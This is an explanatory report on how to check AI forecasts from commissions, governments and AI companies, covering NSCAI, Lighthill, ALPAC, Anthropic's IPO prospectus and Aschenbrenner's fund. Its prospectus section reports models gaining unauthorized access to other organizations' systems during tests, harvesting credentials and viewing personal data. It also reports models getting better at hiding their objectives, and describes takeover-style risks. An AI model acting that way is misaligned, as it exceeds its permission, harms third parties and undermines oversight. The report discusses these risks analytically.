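Chinese models are close behind American ones, regardless of what Beijing spends or intends. In April 2026 Chan put the gap at "several months or more", with American models clearly ahead on benchmarks of math, coding and long tasks. The gap to the best American models is larger, because American labs have stronger models they have not released. Benchmarks can also miss differences in practical use. Even so, the lead may be only several months, which gives little comfort to a government that hopes to rely on it.

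In the same December 2023 statement in which he got the spending wrong, Wang correctly wrote that the United States led in large language models and that China was a "fast follower". A reader who dismissed the whole statement because Scale wanted contracts, or because the spending ratio was false, would have missed a good forecast.

The spending figures would have misled most people in the opposite direction, by suggesting that China was years behind. By Aberdeen's count, American technology companies had spent about 13 times as much as Chinese ones on AI infrastructure. Chan gives several reasons why the gap in AI progress is much smaller. Chinese labs have found ways to get more out of fewer chips, and they rent computing power abroad. Some have smuggled chips or trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chan thinks distillation explains only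 part of the progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations.

China has stayed close to the United States in AI while spending far less, which weakens the usual argument for a larger American budget. More money may not extend the American lead, and some of it might do more good protecting models from copying or enforcing existing chip rules.

China's intentions matter most to a government deciding whether to propose joint limits on AGI research, because such limits are easier to agree with a rival that isn't racing. They matter much less to a minister responsible for protecting the power grid. Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models, so an attacker could use one without Beijing's involvement. The minister needs a forecast of what those models will be able to do and when.

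## Checking a government commission or technology assessment

Ministers who need a forecast of AI often appoint a commission to write it. Commissions look more neutral than generals or chief executives because their members come from several professions and often from both parties. But whoever appoints a commission also writes its question, picks its members and decides what kind of document it will produce. These choices are usually public long before the forecast is, and reading them takes no expertise in AI. A reader can start by checking whether the terms of reference allowed the members to recommend spending less.

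### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its defense law for fiscal year 2019 to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security. Records that NSCAI (2020) released to a privacy group show that the law set nine topics, including how to "maintain a technological advantage", how to "foster greater emphasis and investments" in research, and the risks and ethics of military AI. None covered whether the United States was about to lose its lead, or what more research money would achieve. Members who concluded that the country was already spending enough would have had little to write on several of the topics.

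The next thing to check is the membership. NSCAI lists who nominated each of its 15 members. The nominators were the secretaries of Defense and Commerce and leaders of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees. They came from both parties, but none represented the committees that weigh AI research against other uses of public money.

Four members worked for companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore directed Google's cloud AI business, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing and a $100 million Pentagon fund for buying commercial AI products.

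According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, Horvitz abstained from drafting the recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. That addressed his own conflict of interest, but not the question of who had been left out of the commission. In Hendrix's interview *AI and National Security*, the technology scholar Lucy Suchman described the members as basically current and former bosses of big technology companies. That is an exaggeration, since they also included a university president, a NASA laboratory scientist and former defense officials. The companies knew more about the best AI systems than almost anyone else, so a commission without them would have been less biased but probably worse informed.

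The form of the output is the clearest sign of what the commission was for. NSCAI's *Final Report*, which members approved in March 2021, names two guiding principles, transparency and "the need for action". A judge had ordered the commission to open its meetings after a privacy group sued. The report came with draft laws and executive orders, and the members presented it as a consensus, so Congress got no minority view. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they had "a duty to convince the leaders in the U.S. government" to pay, and that this was no time for "fears of deficit spending". They openly argued for a course of action, but it becomes a problem when other people quote their argument as a finding.

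### A forecast that could hardly fail

In the commission's best-known forecast, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told Congress that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years if current trends did not change (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021).

The commission gave no probability and did not define "leader". If China leads in 2031, the forecast was right, but if it doesn't, the forecast still isn't proven wrong, because either the trends changed or China had the might and didn't use it. Axios' headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, dropped these qualifications and added a remedy, which is what Manski calls media overreach. At the commission's final meeting, Schmidt made a more modest claim that was easier to check, saying that the United States was ahead but China was catching up. Axios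 put the American lead at a few years.

To decide on the money, Congress needed a conditional forecast, with the funding and without it, and the commission did not supply one.

### Where the $32 billion came from, and what Congress paid

The commission asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reported that three civilian agencies together were then due to spend a little more than $1 billion a year.

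NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* sets out the steps as $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion, or $62 billion over five years. For $8 million of training and extra staff for American diplomats, the table's detail column lists six items, the smallest of them $400,000, which add up to $7 million. The column is blank for the $62 billion. The steps seem to come from a doubling rule rather than a count of laboratories, researchers or computers. A footnote calls all the figures initial estimates, but the chair and vice chair wrote that the report probably "underplays" the investment needed.

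Official totals are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The last column below leaves out the Pentagon's share.

| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal AI research outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (White House request) |

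Congress probably spent more than the White House requested for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*, reports that Congress rejected most of the deep cuts proposed for science, though the National Science Foundation, a large funder of AI research, still lost funding. If spending stayed near its 2025 level, it reached about a tenth of the target.

Think tanks kept using the target to judge spending. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares spending in 2025 with the target and finds that the country "has fallen far short". SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, called the shortfall a gap that threatens American dominance. The shortfall matters only if there was a reason for choosing that target.

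Other kinds of AI spending grew much faster. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of Pentagon AI contracts at $269 million in 2022 and $4.3 billion in 2024. The commission had wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI, but the totals do not show how much of the growth the commission caused or which companies gained. The commission also suggested perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives, but its supporters had been pushing for the money before the commission reported.

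### How the forecast stands

Half of the ten years have passed, and the commission was right about the direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Part of its evidence is the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two unlabeled answers. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,449, a 54-point lead that means people prefer the American model's answer about 58% of the time. Chan saw a larger gap on harder tasks, but the American lead is still much smaller than the few years that Axios reported in 2021.

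The case for the remedy looks weaker, because China narrowed the gap while spending far less. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China. CSIS's better argument for the research budget is that companies underinvest in work such as AI security and in understanding how models reach their answers. That argument holds whether or not China is about to take the lead.

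### Two assessments that came before cuts

Sponsors can also want a reason to stop paying. In 1964 the U.S. Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which all funded research on machine translation, wanted advice on whether to continue. The government had spent about $20 million on this research, mainly hoping to read Russian science. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation themselves.

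The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, first examined whether the government was short of translators, and found more translators than work. It then compared costs, and found that machine output needed so much human editing that it was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, readers rated sentences from human and machine translations of the same Russian texts, and the machine translations scored worse. The report saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended funding linguistics and tools to help human translators. Most American funding for machine translation then stopped for more than a decade.

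Each of those steps could have come out the other way, which is good evidence that the committee was trying to find something out. But it had studied a narrow question, the American government's need for translations from Russian, and its forecast was much broader. The Air Force had been using machine translation to skim Russian papers since 1964 and adopted a better program, Systran, in 1970. A rough translation was useful to a reader who only needed to know whether a paper was worth translating properly.

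In the second case, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most of the country's academic AI research, was receiving more and more applications for money, including from Donald Michie's robotics group in Edinburgh. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, for a personal view of the field. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill approved of automation for specific industrial tasks and of computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots.

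Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program searches for a plan by trying every possibility, and there are ten choices at each step, it has 100,000 plans to check for five steps and ten billion for ten. Programs that succeeded on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones unless people supplied them with a lot of knowledge about the subject. This was a sound criticism of the methods of the time, and researchers had promised much more than they delivered. Afterwards the council ended support for AI at all but a few universities.

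The historian Jon Agar found in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. The arrangement was more vulnerable to its sponsor's influence than ALPAC's because it had only one author and a funder with more applications than it wanted to pay for. Unlike the American commission, the council printed replies from AI researchers, including Michie, in the same volume, so readers could see which claims the experts disputed.

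### Japan's plan as an American forecast

Britain restored its AI funding within a decade, largely because of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey program, worth about £350 million, which funded AI and other computing research. Expert systems had begun to find commercial uses since Lighthill wrote, but fear of falling behind was a major reason for the new funding.

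In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate computing, and proposed a US national center for the kind of AI that Feigenbaum worked on. He had also co-founded two companies that sold it. That year, DARPA was preparing to ask Congress to fund its Strategic Computing program, and supporters could point to Japan as the reason for urgency.

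The argument used the Japanese government's published goals as a forecast of what it would achieve. The plan, its budget and its laboratory were real, but the argument made no allowance for failure. The project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent roughly $400 million. The ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it, and the project's specialized parallel computers had little commercial success, partly because ordinary machines had improved so quickly.

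When a budget argument cites a rival government's plan, a reader can check how often that government has met its earlier technology targets. In 1983 Japan's record would have looked mixed, because it had recently done very well in memory chips. That success was a fair reason for concern, but it came from making a known product better and more cheaply, while the Fifth Generation project required research breakthroughs.

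### Following £47 billion back to its source

Official forecasts of AI's benefits deserve to be checked in the same way as forecasts of its dangers. In January 2025 the British government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The technology minister had asked Matt Clifford, a start-up investor, to work out how AI could help the economy grow, so the terms of reference assumed that it could. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. In its press release, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it, and added that the gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

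The first step is to work out what the number measures. Britain's output was then about £2.9 trillion. Growth of an extra 1.5% a year for ten years multiplies it by

1.015^10 ≈ 1.16

so output ends up 16% higher, a gain of about £465 billion in the tenth year. Dividing that by ten gives roughly £47 billion. On this reading, £47 billion is the amount by which the gain grows each year. Most readers would take it for the size of the gain, which would average about £250 billion over the decade. An official figure that a careful reader can misread by a factor of five is not much use for deciding how much to spend.

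The second step is to find the model. *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a January 2024 paper by IMF staff, gives the same 16% for Britain in the most favorable of its three scenarios. The staff were mainly studying how AI might affect inequality. In that scenario, they assumed that AI would help many workers more than it replaced them and would also raise productivity strongly, so the productivity boost was an input to the model. Turning the 16% into 1.5% a year also requires assuming that the whole gain arrives within ten years.

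The third step is to look for an estimate built on different assumptions. The economist Daron Acemoglu published one for the United States in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It has the same form as the rough model for the ministry at the start of this report:

- AI can do or assist with about 20% of work, by value.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
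- The saving on that work is about 14% of its total cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu put the effect on output at around 1%, compared with 16% in the IMF scenario.

The low estimate is no safer to plan on, because Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision and the savings from experiments with early chatbots, which could do far less than the AI agents companies use now. But comparing the two estimates shows that a finance minister who plans around the British figure is relying on assumptions about adoption and productivity. The words "as much as", "if fully embraced" and "up to" signal this, but headlines usually leave them out.

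### Bodies designed to resist their sponsors

Congress once had an agency designed to avoid these problems. It founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members did not want to depend on the executive branch for technical advice about projects it was promoting. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the agency, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Congressional committees requested most of the studies. For each one, the staff assembled an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests.

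OTA's reports also usually set out several policy options with the likely consequences of each, rather than recommending one. This removes much of the reason to slant a forecast, because the staff have no preferred option to defend, and members of Congress can see which facts would favor which choice.

OTA could give unwelcome answers. In 1984, a year after President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged a near-perfect defense too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it.

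In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the agency as part of its budget cuts, saving about $22 million a year. Critics said that other bodies did similar work and, more seriously, that OTA's reports often arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. The balanced board protected individual studies from one party's pressure, but Congress could still stop funding the agency.

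The *International AI Safety Report* goes further in separating evidence from policy by making no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries and several international organizations nominate an advisory panel. The writers control the content and describe disagreements among experts instead of settling them by vote. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

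Governments still chose the report's subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. Readers can learn from the report how strong the evidence for a danger is, but not what benefits a restriction would sacrifice. Annual publication is also slow for this field. Bengio had to add a late note to the first edition about OpenAI's new o3 model because its test results came out after the writing had finished.

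Readers can apply these checks to a commission before it exists. A U.S. Senate bill would create an Economy of the Future Commission to develop "consensus legislative recommendations" on economic changes caused by AI. This mandate treats the changes as given and calls for laws to deal with them. It also calls for consensus, which would tend to hide how much the members' forecasts about jobs and wages differ. Congress could instead request a set of options, each with an estimate of its effects and the names of the members who dispute it.

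## Checking what AI companies tell investors

Members of a government commission rarely lose anything when its forecast fails. A company that raises money on a forecast has reason to guess high, but not too high, because it will need investors again.

A high forecast can add billions of dollars to a company's value. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that it took in $17 billion in the three months to September. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, so buyers paid about 22 times annual revenue. If that ratio held, persuading them to expect another $1 billion a year would have added about $22 billion to the company's value.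 A higher value also lets a company sell a smaller stake for each dollar it raises, and makes the shares it offers to new staff more attractive.

The consequences of a missed forecast come later. Investors who feel misled pay less in the next round, and staff whose shares have lost value can leave for a rival. If the forecast was in a public filing, investors can also sue.

### When a company can be sued over a forecast

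Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. The SEC reviews the prospectus but does not vouch for its accuracy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the contents are accurate. Buyers can sue for their losses if a prospectus contains an important false statement or misleads them by leaving out a fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

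Since 1995 American law has also given companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, meaning forecasts, plans and targets. Investors who sue over a failed forecast generally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and included specific warnings, or if they cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbor covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings. It therefore doesn't cover a private company's pitch deck, though investors who sue over one usually have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

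Courts still give forecasts in a prospectus some protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Most companies avoid the risk of a lawsuit by leaving revenue forecasts out of the prospectus and filling it with warnings, since investors don't sue over dangers that never arrive. A specific number in a prospectus therefore deserves more trust than the same number in a pitch deck, but a warning may be there only because including it carried little legal risk.

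### Comparing what a company tells different audiences

A company makes claims to private investors, the SEC, customers, staff and the public, and each of them can punish a false claim in a different way. Comparing the claims takes four steps:

1. Collect what the company has told each audience about the same thing, with dates. Its papers for lawmakers belong on the list too.
2. Convert the statements to the same units. In April 2026 Anthropic had a "run rate" of $30 billion a year, which usually means the latest month's revenue times 12. But its revenue for the whole first quarter was $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. Both figures were correct, and the gap came from very fast growth in March.
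3. Write down what each audience could do if the statement proved false.
4. Look for differences that the dates and definitions do not explain, and ask which version the company would have to defend in court.

A difference between the two statements does not prove that the company lied. The company may have learned something between them, or one of them may be an executive's personal opinion.

### The 2023 pitch deck

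In April 2023 TechCrunch published parts of a pitch deck Anthropic was showing investors. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion to build a model ten times as capable as the best AI at the time. Anthropic wrote in the deck that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

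An investor who believed this had a strong reason to invest right away instead of waiting for a later round. A month earlier, Anthropic had told the public something different. Its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* said that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The two statements are compatible, since keeping methods secret slows a company's rivals as well as the field. But the public read about Anthropic's restraint while investors read that some company would soon win the race permanently.

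The forecast is hard to score because the deck did not define "best" or "too far ahead". Read strictly, it implies that one company's lead should be growing by now. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" in June, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. By late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and that the practical quality of its models had suffered for a time.

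The deck's plural "companies" could also mean a small group that outsiders could no longer join. That reading has held up better, because the American leaders of 2026 were all building large models by 2023. But Chan estimates that several Chinese labs are only months behind, which is a small gap for a lead that is supposed to be impossible to close.

As of December 2026 the forecast has been wrong so far, but it could still come true because the "subsequent cycles" have barely started. A company whose AI did most of its research might improve faster than its rivals and keep extending its lead. Anthropic is pursuing this, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a warning to investors that the business will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. A company already too far ahead to catch would not need to give that warning.

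### Revenue of $18 billion

Early in 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecasts. The company now projected sales of up to $18 billion for 2026, four times the previous year's, and $55 billion for 2027. It also expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2028, longer than it had previously forecast.

The revenue forecast was far too low. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion. If July sales came in evenly, Anthropic passed its full-year forecast around July 10. By the end of September, its revenue had reached $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, nearly three times the top of the projection and not far short of the figure for 2027.

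The cash forecast has also been too pessimistic so far. Tully calculates that Anthropic had about $3.5 billion of cash left over after paying for equipment in the first half of 2026. That surplus may not last, because $70 billion of its computing and infrastructure commitments fall due within 12 months.

Anthropic wanted money from the people who saw these projections, and it still guessed low. One explanation is that a company that expects to raise money again gains more from beating a forecast than from missing a higher one. Another is that hardly anyone, probably including the forecasters, would have believed $50 billion. It is hard for outsiders to tell a deliberately cautious forecast from an honest underestimate.

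Anthropic also needed a forecast to decide how much computing power to order. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admits in its prospectus that it underestimated its needs. Because of the underestimate, it had to rent capacity at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's explanation that this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

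A company's orders also imply a forecast, and the company loses money if that forecast is wrong. By early November Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Tully examined $630 billion of an earlier total and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that $630 billion. The $70 billion due in the next year is about equal to a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace, before any other expenses. Anthropic has large cash reserves, but over a few years the orders make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

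Anthropic's future growth is very uncertain. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million. Four more quarters of 47% growth would take quarterly revenue from $17 billion to about $79 billion, while four quarters of 10% growth would take it to $25 billion. Anthropic's forecast error in early 2026 is no reason to expect the next forecast to be too low as well.

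### OpenAI's memo about its rival

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its computing capacity with Anthropic's. Companies measure the size of data centers by the electricity they use, in gigawatts, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Quartz gives the figures:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2025, as OpenAI counted it | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
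| OpenAI's forecast | "Low-double-digit" gigawatts within a year | 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's longer forecast | 30 gigawatts by 2030 | None reported |

OpenAI described itself as "materially ahead and widening". Its lead does grow in gigawatts, from half a gigawatt to two or more, but the ratio between the companies' capacities would hardly change. OpenAI had 1.36 times Anthropic's capacity in 2025, and it would have about 1.4 times as much if its "low-double-digit" forecast means 10 or 11 gigawatts and Anthropic reaches 7 to 8.

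The figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI can count its own capacity for 2025, but it has to estimate Anthropic's. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts for 2030 is a plan that depends on investors believing it, because the company needs their money to build the data centers. An investor can ask how much of that capacity is running, under construction, under contract, or only intended. OpenAI takes the least risk with its forecast for Anthropic, because it loses little if that forecast proves too low.

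Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called his company's approach to buying capacity conservative and said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly. OpenAI replied in its memo that this caution now looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Six months later, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that OpenAI was right on this point.

OpenAI's lead in computing power didn't necessarily give it a lasting advantage. When OpenAI wrote the memo, Anthropic had 40% of American companies' spending on AI and OpenAI had 27%, down from 50%. When reporters asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a recent deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027. It has since signed much larger contracts, including up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*).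 The forecast of 7 to 8 gigawatts therefore looks more likely to be too low than too high, but outsiders can't tell from spending spread over several years how many gigawatts Anthropic will have at the end of 2027.

### What Anthropic's prospectus says about danger

Companies have to list the risks of buying their shares. By Mills's count, Anthropic used about 70,000 words to do this, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The passage that drew the most attention says that people within the company, other researchers, regulators, policymakers and the industry have raised concerns that, without proper safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full.

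Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's prospectus is frank about the danger of AI. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot", because Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling its models as an ordinary technical problem. They disagree partly because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

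On extinction, that second comparison supports Mowshowitz. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but the prospectus's passage on existential risk gives no probability. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The prospectus describes the same kind of danger, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives no date.

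An investor who read only the prospectus would not learn that Amodei, who runs the company, thinks the chance of the worst outcome is at least one in ten. The omission may be innocent, since his percentages are a personal guess and lawyers would be reluctant to present a guess as the company's estimate.

The prospectus makes claims about AI doing AI research that are at least as strong as the public statements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's models already write much of the company's code, a proportion that keeps rising, and they do more and more of its research, including its work on safety. If those models misbehaved, they could introduce weaknesses into the training of future ones. Anthropic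 also warns that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline, because they have become better at hiding their objectives.

In its amended filing of November 2, Anthropic went further, writing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a level at which its safety policy calls for extra precautions. Readers can't discount this claim in the usual way, by asking which result Anthropic would prefer, because it worries some investors and attracts others. Faster research is the danger and, according to Mowshowitz, also the core of the business plan.

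The most informative parts of the risk section describe things that have already happened, because a company can less easily distort a past event than a possible one. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that people had bypassed its safeguards and might do so again.

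Some critics expect the share sale to make Anthropic less cautious. The prospectus partly supports this view, since Anthropic concedes that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. In a September draft, it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). But the seven founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, so new shareholders can't vote the management out for being too careful. They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep staff.

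### Whether warnings help sell shares

Many of Anthropic's starkest public warnings came in the months before the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing on June 1 in a short notice that gave no price, because US rules restrict how a company can promote its shares before selling them. Three days later it published an essay by Clark and Marina Favaro about AI that designs and trains its own successors, or "recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described a narrower request, that labs be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors.

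*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that recursive self-improvement is distant, and that science-fiction scenarios may work if the aim is to scare people or "persuade them to give you money". Investors might well read a warning that a product will soon be dangerously powerful as a promise that it will soon be very valuable. But DeepLearning.AI makes its money teaching people to use AI, so it has an interest in a calmer story.

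One counterargument is that much of the alarm came from employees and did not obviously help the company. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI argues that no bank selling a company's shares wants such headlines just before it meets investors, and that companies spend money suppressing them. This argument is persuasive about the employees, who would lose money if the share sale went badly, but less so about essays that the company planned and published itself.

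CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and that its shares opened 34% above the offer price on November 19. Investors were not frightened off, but Anthropic's revenue had grown 13-fold in a year, so it would probably have sold its shares easily whatever its staff said about extinction.

The dispute is sharpest over Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and called too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) presents three explanations, one from the company and two from outsiders.

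- The first is Anthropic's own, that the model could help criminals break into computer systems.
- Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, accepted this but said that the program was also good for the brand. It made Anthropic look like a leader on security, and it appealed to the executives who buy security products.
- Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, shared the safety concern but thought it likely that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone.

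OpenAI's memo to investors cited an article by the analyst Ben Thompson that raised the same possibility of a shortage.

Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic less revenue than the model's price implies. Estimates at the time suggested that the company could charge about five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model, but it could earn more that way only if it had the computers to serve more customers. The prospectus, in which Anthropic admits that it underestimated its needs, suggests that it had few to spare. Its defenders can also point to its offer to cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs.

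The shortage does not show that the danger was invented. Anthropic repeated the general claim in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring a lawsuit. It wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar limited release for its own cybersecurity product, which could mean that both companies saw the same danger or the same marketing opportunity.

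Nobody has isolated how much withholding the model helped Anthropic's share sale. The company's valuation rose from about $380 billion before the announcement to $965 billion in May, but its revenue run rate had already jumped by 58% in March. A company can profit from withholding a model and still be right to withhold it. Outsiders will learn more from how the company treats a dangerous model when it has spare computing capacity.

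### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast and started a fund based on it at about the same time. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argued from two trends. The computing power that labs used to train their best models was growing about threefold a year, and better methods were making each unit of computing about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends give a roughly tenfold gain each year.

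Aschenbrenner extended the trends to 2027, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work alone, and called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by then. He also expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centers and power stations, and the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

His investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, had early backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the main US share index rose about 6%.

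On one reading, the essay was an advertisement. Fund managers usually charge a yearly fee on the money they manage, so every reader who invested would pay Aschenbrenner whether or not AGI arrived in 2027. If the essay also persuaded other people to buy shares in chip makers and power companies, the fund's holdings would rise in value. On the other reading, he was staking money and his reputation on being right, while most commentators who name a date for AGI lose nothing if they are wrong. He was also open about the firm from the start.

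The fund is good evidence that he believed the forecast it bets on, but that forecast is only part of the essay. The fund makes money if companies spend heavily on chips and electricity, even if the AI they build disappoints, and he can sell the shares before 2027. The spending forecast looks good, given Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments and OpenAI's plan in April to spend about $600 billion by the end of the decade. But the fund's gains are very little evidence about whether AI will be doing researchers' jobs in 2027, and no evidence about a government AGI project.

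Large American investment funds have to report most of their US shareholdings to the SEC every quarter, so readers can compare what a fund manager predicts with what the fund owns. The reports can come out up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and they leave out short sales, which are bets that a share will fall. Even so, if a fund sold its chip shares while its manager still predicted AGI within a year, readers would have good reason to doubt the prediction.

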